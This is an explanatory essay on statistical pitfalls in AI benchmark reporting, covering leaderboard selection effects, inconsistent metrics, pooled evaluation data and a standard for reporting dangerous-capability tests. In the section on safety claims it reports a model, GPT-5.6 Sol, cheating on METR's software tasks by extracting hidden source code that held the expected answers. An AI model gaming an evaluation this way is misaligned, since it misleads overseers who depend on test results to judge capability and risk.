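Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model once each, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average of the ten scores will be about right, but the highest will be about 6 points too high on average (1.54 standard deviations). With 27 versions, the expected excess is about 8 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, an ordinary error bar will be centred on this inflated number.

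In practice the errors aren't independent, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, the expected excess becomes

1.54 × 4 × √(1 − ρ)

Yang and Chen measured this correlation in five versions of a small Qwen model. They got 0.46 when they treated questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole MMLU subjects as the sample. With the formula, the first value gives an excess of 4.5 points and the second gives 1.7. Even if a developer reveals how many versions there were, an outsider can't correct the score precisely without knowing how similar they were.

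The versions may also differ in quality, in which case choosing the highest-scoring one is partly a sensible way to develop a model. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, as large as the error. The highest of ten scores would be about 8.7 points above the average. Half of that gap would be real improvement and the rest luck that disappears in the next test.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

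*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers tested many unreleased versions at once under false names and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory had any. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

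To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points. But a developer that can test two identical copies and keep the higher score can exploit this noise, gaining about 6 points on average.

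The two sides also disagree about how much selection raises scores. The paper's figures for its simulation are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

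Arena's estimate of 11 points seems reasonable for models with many votes, but the inflation would be larger for models with fewer. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so if Arena's estimate describes that case, it implies a standard error of about 5. With the standard error of 11 in the Aya-Vision experiment, the best version would score about 25 points too high. Both figures are far below 100 points, so a gain that large would have to come mainly from differences between the versions, and much of it would then be real quality. Arena also makes this argument, and considers helping developers find their best model a benefit of testing.

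A model that really is better on Arena may still not be better at what a buyer needs. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that including 70% Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit for other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. If it does, developers who get more of Arena's data can raise their models' Arena scores without making the models much better at anything else.

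In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version that people could download. A buyer who had relied on the original entry would have seen the score of a different model from the one available to download.

#### What changed in Arena's rules

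Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, for example three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets developers test multiple versions privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. Arena shares the results only with the developer. A later edition, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

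Other rules have become stricter. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test to avoid a bad score. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired from its contests, which partly answers the paper's complaint that 205 models had silently stopped appearing.

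Arena's main protection against selection is now to label a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. How well this works depends on whether the score still includes votes from the private test. If it combines 3,000 of those votes with 2,000 new ones, an initial excess of 11 points falls only to about 7. If Arena used only the new votes, the excess would disappear immediately. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether the old ones still count.

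#### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Buyers seldom know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many undisclosed versions it would take to make a lead unconvincing.

The top model on the first Open LLM Leaderboard led its nearest rival from another provider by 2.61 standard errors. If the two were equally good, one version would get that far ahead by luck about 0.45% of the time. With several versions, the chance that at least one does so is at most 0.45% times the number of versions. This upper bound reaches 5% at 11 versions. Yang and Chen's more exact method, which allows for similar versions, raises that number to between 13 and 17 under their main assumptions. The lead would therefore still be convincing if the provider had privately tested ten versions, but not if it had tested 27. The third-place model had a lead of 1.81 standard errors,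 and three versions were enough to make that lead unconvincing.

Nobody has shown that either developer tried so many versions. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, a different leaderboard. The calculation also assumes that the developer chose its list of versions in advance, so it doesn't apply if the developer kept adjusting the model in response to each score.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of versions they tested and a record of when they finalized the list. A declared number is hard to verify, though. Retesting the chosen version on new questions is simpler, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over to them.

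Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish. If two equally good models are run on 20 independent tests, each will lead on about ten by chance. A developer that publishes only eight of its model's ten wins can show its model ahead on every reported test without misreporting any scores. Readers could detect this selection from a list of every benchmark the developer ran, but not from error bars on the published scores.

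### A launch table that kept changing

All of these problems occurred in the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's announcement included a table comparing Astra with other models. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of the page to trace how the figures changed over about a day.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's lead changed from about 10 points to 20 and then 15, although neither model had changed.

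All of these percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the test probably has 41 problems. In that case, Astra solved 40, and Fable's total went from 36 to 32 to 34. If two equally good models each took a separate sample of 41 such problems, a gap as large as 40 to 36 would arise about one time in five, and a gap as large as 40 to 32 about one time in 70. The change from 36 to 32, between 2:30 and 5:15 p.m., could therefore have changed a careful reader's mind about whether Astra's lead was luck.

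OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had corrected the figures so that users could make meaningful comparisons. Some of the changes helped competitors, such as an increase in Fable 5.1's score on a health benchmark from 56.6% to 58.1%. Forlini also reports that companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests themselves, so a change of source might explain some of the differences.

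A published score may come from a setting that customers can't buy. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was considering changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that it doesn't sell for that model. A note on the page read "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum selects the most favorable result, and it also means that two rows of the table may describe the same model at effort levels with different prices.

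Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that such late changes are common because the model version, harness and grading setup are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to state what changed in the test. Readers could have learned from a one-line note beside each revised figure whether Fable's ten-point drop came from a different source, a different setting or a correction.

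### Metrics with the same name

Two companies can also use the same name for different quantities. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its own test. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model.

Artificial Analysis's figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. A model may answer a question or decline to. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

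incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This fraction excludes correct answers. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, but many readers will mistake it for the share of all answers that are false.

In November 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis published a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model failed to answer 40% of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to 59% of that 40%, or about 24% of all questions. A buyer who thought the rate applied to all questions would expect more than twice as many wrong answers.

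The hallucination rate can rank models in the opposite order from the one a buyer wants. Suppose model X answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and declines one. Its hallucination rate is 90%. Model Y answers 40 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 36, so its rate is 40%. Y's lower rate makes it look far more trustworthy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The hallucination rate is still useful to some buyers. Users who ask about obscure facts that no model is likely to answer correctly care a great deal about whether the model will decline to answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on which X would get 81 and Y would get 16. Anyone who quotes the hallucination rate should also quote the accuracy, so that readers can work out the share of wrong answers.

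Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar conversion for the 4.2% figure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University told Forlini that the model's system card gives barely any details of the internal test and omits even the number of questions. Both rates fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's from 12.2% to 4.2% and Artificial Analysis's from 92% to 51%. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the newer model makes up fewer answers than its predecessor, but can't use OpenAI's 4.2% to compare it with another company's model.

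A test can also change while keeping its name. In October, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from which it had removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 51% before the change, in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% after it, in November, which might look like a decline. Removing easy questions mainly lowers accuracy and might hardly affect a rate that ignores correct answers, but only testing both models on the same version would show whether the newer one is worse.

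Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes how Arena fixed two misleading metrics. Its "Bash Recovery" score measured how quickly an agent recovered from a command-line error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. In October 2026, Arena started counting failures per command and renamed the score "Bash Reliability". Its "Steerability" score had a similar flaw. It covered only what a model did after a user corrected it, so models that needed fewer corrections gained nothing. Arena announced each new definition with the reason for the change and warned that many models' command-line scores had shifted, whereas the Astra table has no note of this kind.

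### What a buyer can safely conclude

A buyer can use a table of bare scores to make a shortlist. The scores can show that a model can do a certain kind of task under some conditions, and the buyer may rule out models that have never done well at it. The scores rarely justify choosing between two models a few points apart. For agents, even a 30-point gap may come from different scaffolds, so the buyer should first find out whether both models used the same one.

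The evidence is much stronger if one tester with no stake in the result chose the benchmark beforehand, ran both released models in the same setup, and reports an interval for the difference in scores that excludes zero. The buyer can then conclude that one model is better under those settings at questions like those in the benchmark. ISED asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, partly so that readers can judge whether they need a further independent test.

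Winning on twenty benchmarks is more convincing than winning on one, but not twenty times as convincing, because the wins may all have the same cause. For example, if the developer ran its own model at maximum effort throughout and copied its rivals' scores from leaderboards that used a lower setting, its model may have the same advantage on every benchmark.

Composite indices reduce the effect of luck on any one test, but their rankings depend on which tests they include. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces an early assessment in which Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis presented version 4.2 of the index, which includes tests of document reasoning and long office projects. Five days later, it reported that Astra was six points ahead of its predecessor.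 The new set of tests probably explains the difference. Neither version is wrong, but a buyer who needs a model for office documents should look at the scores on those tests separately.

A good overall score also doesn't guarantee the particular quality a buyer needs. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong scores on the general index, such as MiniMax M2, did badly on AA-Omniscience because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leaders on most general tests, did well. A law firm that wants a model to admit when it doesn't know a case could easily pick the wrong one by relying on the general ranking.

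Price can matter more than the remaining difference in quality. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the general index at their maximum effort settings, but Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost of $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable. At its lowest effort setting, Astra cost $0.82 per task. Buyers need both the score and the cost at the setting they would pay for, but a table that lists only maximum scores omits the costs and the lower settings.

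No published test will match a buyer's own work exactly. For an expensive or risky purchase, it is safest to run both models on a few hundred of the buyer's own tasks, with the settings and software the buyer intends to use. With 300 tasks and success rates around 85%, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, and less if the buyer compares the results task by task. If neither model is clearly ahead, the buyer can choose on price, speed or privacy with little risk of missing a large difference in quality.

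## How scattered results hold back later research

Researchers who track AI progress or study which benchmarks are still useful need far more scores than they could produce themselves, across many models and benchmarks, so they combine other people's published results. They have to find the scores, work out which ones refer to the same model and benchmark, convert them to one format, remove duplicates, and decide which runs are similar enough to compare.

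Gathering scattered results takes a lot of work. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how many benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. They searched 61 developers' reports for commonly used benchmarks and chose 60, and 23 researchers recorded the properties and top scores of each. A benchmark often had several leaderboards with different test setups, and many leaderboards were out of date. The researchers had to leave out some benchmarks, including the well-known BIG-Bench, because they couldn't find suitable leaderboard data.

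### Matching names

Batzner and colleagues list the most frequently tested models in the Every Eval Ever store. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Together they would be second, just ahead of GPT-4. A program can merge the two entries by ignoring hyphens, but this makes it easier to overlook that Anthropic released two different models under that name, in June and October 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the gap in ability between those two models is about four times the gap between the June model and GPT-4o.

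The software behind Evaluation Cards first looks for a name in a list of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes certain endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model. A name that still doesn't match stays unchanged until a person reviews it. Removing the endings brings more results together, but compression can change a model's score, so the software also keeps the original name.

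When Reuel and colleagues checked the matches by hand, benchmark names had the most errors. If errors in model, metric and benchmark names are independent, all three are matched correctly about 66% of the time. The share of results with all three correct may be higher, because a few common names, which are probably easier to match, account for many results. It could be lower for new sources, because the researchers had refined the matching rules on the same data.

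### Tracing a score to its source

Even a correct name can be too vague. Evaluation Cards therefore gives each score a path with up to five levels. For the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", the path is:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family: related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite: benchmarks that one source presents together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 |
| Split: a part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
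| Metric | Accuracy |

A researcher who sees only "MATH" might compare this score with another model's score on the full benchmark. The path prevents that mistake, but two scores with the same path may still come from different test conditions. Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The path has no level for settings such as reasoning effort, and these are usually missing from the rest of the record too.

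### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever tries to spare researchers some of this work. Each record has up to five blocks of information:

- the source, including who ran the test and whether they developed the model
- the model and how the tester accessed it
- the settings
- the scores and what they mean
- optionally, the prompt, answer and mark for each item

The fourth block is needed because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic output but poor on a test of working code. Harnesses also differ in how they record whether a higher or lower score is better. The lm-eval-harness files record whether higher is better, while Every Eval Ever records whether lower is better, so the converter has to reverse the value.

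Converters do most of the reformatting. The HELM converter combines information from at least four files per run. Conversion can also introduce errors. If an item in an lm-eval-harness log has no numerical score, the converter scores it zero and marks it incorrect, so a later researcher could mistake a missing score for a wrong answer.

Contributors may leave most settings blank. A stricter format would have excluded most existing results, because their sources rarely include the temperature or output limit. But the missing settings make many records of little use for comparing models.

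Every run gets its own identifier, so the store can hold conflicting results for the same model and benchmark. For example, it keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, with the name of the harness beside each. Maintainers can label a record as disputed, replaced or retracted, but they don't edit or delete it. They also don't decide which of two valid runs is correct, which is sensible because both scores may be right for their own setup. But researchers still have to remove duplicates themselves, because averaging all the records gives extra weight to results that several sources have copied.

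By May 2026, the store's 31 formats covered 2,273 benchmarks. Its count of 22,235 models is probably too high because it includes duplicates, such as the two spellings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 stored evaluations would cost between $4,100 and $368,000. They assume 1,000 items per evaluation, with about 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per item. The lower figure is for a very cheap model. The higher one is for an expensive model and adds 60% more text for a model judge.

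Even the higher figure is only $1.60 per evaluation. One agent evaluation in the store, Claude Opus 4.1 running in CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard, cost $412. Models that reason before answering also write far more than 20 tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, the price in the middle estimate, answers of 2,000 tokens would cost $30 per evaluation, or $6.9 million for the whole store. But many of the stored models are small and cheap to run, and nobody would need to rerun the duplicates. The estimate is therefore very rough, but the cost would be too high for most academic groups except under the cheapest assumptions.

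The format works best for text-based tests of single models. It only partly supports tests that use images, votes by human judges, or groups of agents. The store also depends on volunteers and on what testers choose to publish, so it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded.

Contributors can now send some results to Hugging Face, where people go to choose models. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that handles four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. Before posting a score, the converter checks whether the model's page already has the same score or a different one. Hugging Face requires only the benchmark, the task and the score, but the converter adds a link to the full record. Developers can hide results on their own models' pages, so researchers can't assume these pages are complete.

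### Why totals are not enough

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 items and score 83 and 87. In one case, B solves everything that A solves, plus four more items, so they disagree on four items. In another, B alone solves 13 items and A alone solves nine, so they disagree on 22. The published totals are identical, but the standard error of the difference is not. It is approximately

√(D − d²/n) / n

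where D is the number of items on which the models disagree, d is B's lead in items, and n is the number of items. The standard error is about 2.0 points with four disagreements and 4.7 points with 22. The usual 95% interval for B's lead runs from just above 0 to 8 points in the first case, and from −5 to 13 in the second.

The first interval is a little too optimistic, because the usual method is unreliable with so few disagreements. If the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 9 would occur about half the time. Neither result proves that B is better, but the first is much stronger evidence.

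From the totals alone, a reader can tell only that the models disagree on between four and 30 items, so the standard error of the difference between their scores could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that testers publish the difference between two models' scores, its standard error, and the correlation between their item scores. This helps readers compare those two models, but a researcher comparing either one with a third still needs the results for each item.

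Item-level data also matter when a test has several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so the questions are not independent evidence. For Anthropic models on the reading test DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when grouping them by passage. An outsider can make this correction only if the tester publishes each question's score and identifies its passage.

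### Estimating ability and difficulty

Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the answers. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that enough models or items link the tests together.

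Batzner and colleagues fitted this formula to item-level results from GPQA Diamond (198 items and 69 models), the word game Wordle Arena (63 items and 46 models) and JudgeBench, a test of model judges (350 items and 55 models). The Wordle items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, so Batzner and colleagues suggest that Wordle Arena will stay challenging for longer than GPQA.

That conclusion is doubtful because each dataset was fitted separately. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so separate fits have no common zero point. The Wordle items might look hard partly because weaker models attempted them. Fitting the datasets together, using models that took more than one test, would help settle this.

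The formula also assumes that a single ability explains a model's answers. If one model is better at law and another at physics, neither is more able overall. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tests this assumption with item-level data, which such checks require. It counts how often the stronger of two models does worse on an item, and treats a rate of up to 30% as acceptable.

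### Finding faulty questions

If strong models tend to fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for such errors. Of the 200 most strongly flagged items, 95% were mislabelled. Among all flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of unflagged items. People still have to check the flagged items, but they can start with a few hundred instead of reading whole benchmarks.

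Item-level data can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its creators intended. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One of the paper's examples is a set of deduction puzzles from the bAbI benchmark. A model might be told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of.

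OpenEval grouped the puzzles by which models tended to solve them. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The answer shouldn't have affected the grouping if the puzzles tested only deduction. Some models apparently favour certain animals, perhaps because wolves are a more plausible thing to fear. A model's total score would reflect this preference as well as its reasoning, and researchers who saw only the total couldn't have discovered that.

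OpenEval's coverage of models is still uneven. Some of its datasets have answers from as few as 11 models, too few to reliably estimate how well each item separates strong models from weak ones.

### What pooled scores have revealed

Researchers can do some useful work with totals alone. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the leading models. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, and compared it with the standard error of that gap:

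R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 if the gap is large. A benchmark counted as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a benchmark with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If its top score is 90% and its fifth-highest is 87%, their method gives a saturation of 0.87, which is high, whereas using all 1,000 questions gives 0.01, which is low.

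When they tested this choice by using the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

They also had only total scores, so they used the standard error for two independent samples, which is usually larger than the standard error from an item-by-item comparison. With item-level data, some benchmarks that look saturated might still separate the best models.

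The share of saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation. Their evidence is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A larger study would need more results from private tests, and those results are the hardest for outsiders to collect.

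Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, combined 1,324 overall scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a formula similar to the one in item response theory to estimate one ability for each model and one difficulty for each benchmark. Each model had been tested on at least four of the benchmarks, but only about 19% of the possible pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score.

With this method, they could compare models that had never been run on the same test. They estimated that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI now uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

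Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent setups. Others came from outside sources that often ran different models in different scaffolds. If a developer's models usually run in better scaffolds, the formula will attribute some of the scaffolds' advantage to the models. Random differences in setup should partly cancel out over many scores, but a consistent advantage won't. Ho and colleagues could correct for this only if the outside sources described their scaffolds.

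The few detailed records in Every Eval Ever suggest what researchers could do if more records were this detailed. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents, GPT-5.4 solved 45.1% of tasks in both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but the run cost $166 in OpenClaw and $111 in Codex. A reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either scaffold.

### Publishing items without spoiling the test

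The main argument against publishing item-level data is contamination, the risk that later models train on the items and score well from memory. Leaving out the answer key is not enough, because a model's answer marked "correct" reveals the right answer.

The risk of publishing a model's responses to test questions depends on whether the questions are already public. Anyone can download MMLU with its answers, so publishing one more model's responses adds little risk. But publishing the questions from a private test could make it useless for evaluating later models.

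Item-level data can also help expose contamination. Developers use reward models to score other models' answers during training. In the audit of mislabelled items, one leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A model is unlikely to reproduce errors in an answer key unless it has learned from that key or something very similar. The audit describes the result as a sign of contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but doesn't establish which.

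OpenEval's creators argue that the benefits outweigh the risk if testers take precautions, such as keeping some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing everything after a fixed delay. They also point out that running a test already produces the answers, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them.

A tester could also publish only an ID number for each item and each model's mark on it. Each item would need to keep the same ID number in every release. These records would be enough to calculate the standard errors in the example of models A and B, estimate the difficulty of items, and flag suspicious ones, without revealing any questions. Outsiders couldn't see why an item was suspicious, so the tester or a trusted researcher would have to read it. Every Eval Ever's item-level format currently requires the input for each item, so it would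 need a small change to accept records without it.

For private tests, the best default seems to be to publish only the marks, give verified researchers full access, and publish everything once the test is retired. For public benchmarks, contamination is a weak reason to withhold the answers, although testers may still need to respect licences and remove personal data.

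## Checking developers' safety claims against their reports

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the hardest to report openly, because publishing the questions could help an attacker. Outsiders also have more reason to check these evaluations than most others, since companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to give it.

### From a test to a release decision

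A company might announce that its new model is below the company's threshold for biological risk and cite a score of 52% as evidence. The score supports that claim only through several steps of reasoning.

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| Threat | People without specialist training get expert laboratory advice from the model |
| Test | 100 multiple-choice questions on solving laboratory problems |
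| Elicitation | One attempt per question, with an ordinary prompt and the safeguards switched on |
| Score | 52% |
| Comparison | Human experts average 60% |
| Threshold | A score below the experts' average rules out the dangerous ability |
| Conclusion | The model can't give expert advice, so the company can release it with ordinary safeguards |

The threshold relies on an argument that McCaslin and colleagues explain in their own example. Multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that does badly on them would presumably do badly at the real work. A high score would prove less, because a model could pass the test and still be little help in a laboratory.

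Now suppose the company's report leaves out the elicitation step. The model's safety training made it refuse 15 of the 100 questions, and the company marked those as wrong. The model answered 52 of the other 85 correctly, which is 61%. If it would have done as well on the questions it refused, it would score above the threshold for a user who got around the safeguards. A reader who sees only the 52% can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. The company's conclusion may still be right, but nobody outside the company can check it.

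Other missing details can have the same effect. In a fictional report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote as a guide, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but scores 63.7% with a better scaffold, higher limits and the best of five answers. A 60% threshold would fall between those results. The number of questions matters too, because the 95% confidence interval for 52 correct answers out of 100 runs from about 42% to 62%.

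In a June 2026 case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored these attempts: 11.3 hours when it counted them as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

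METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have thought the test supported this conclusion much more strongly than it did.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

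STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for tests of chemical and biological risks, has 28 criteria in six groups. The groups roughly follow the chain of reasoning above.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, how people or a model marked the answers |
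| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion, evidence that would have changed it, time for review before release, disagreements about the results |

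A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for meeting only its stated minimum and 0 otherwise. For example, the criterion on the number of questions has a minimum of stating how many the model answered. If the company used only part of a longer test, the report must also state the length of the original test and how the company chose the questions to get the full point.

The information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's creators published experts' scores and the model report doesn't repeat them, the report gets no credit. This rule is strict, but a company can often comply by copying a few sentences. The rule also avoids a problem with the June 2026 audit of public results, which couldn't distinguish settings that a tester had never published from those published elsewhere.

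McCaslin and colleagues revised their draft of STREAM after comments from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. They also had five people use a late draft to score two model reports, then clarified its wording. They warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because it scores only the reporting.

A total score can also hide a gap in the chain of reasoning that makes a report's conclusion impossible to check, because every criterion is worth the same. A report could meet nearly all of them and score highly without saying which safeguards were active. Readers should look at which criteria a report fails as well as how many.

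### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. All three researchers then reviewed the judgments together and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

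Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. For each of 16, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, so it overstates how well each one did. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, and it left out the human scores that the other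 two included.

Google's results look considerably different alongside human scores. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it beat by a modest margin on each of six tests. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

None of the six results was clearly below the experts' level, so none could rule out a dangerous ability as the 52% in the example above was supposed to. This doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because high scores are weaker evidence of danger than low scores are of safety, and the virology experts had taken a harder version of their test. But a reader who saw the experts' scores would have had good reason to ask what other evidence Google had that the model was safe.

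The seven criteria that no report met included a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Without a sample from Anthropic's private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to reason and plan. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted companies to explain how the results would combine to indicate a higher risk.

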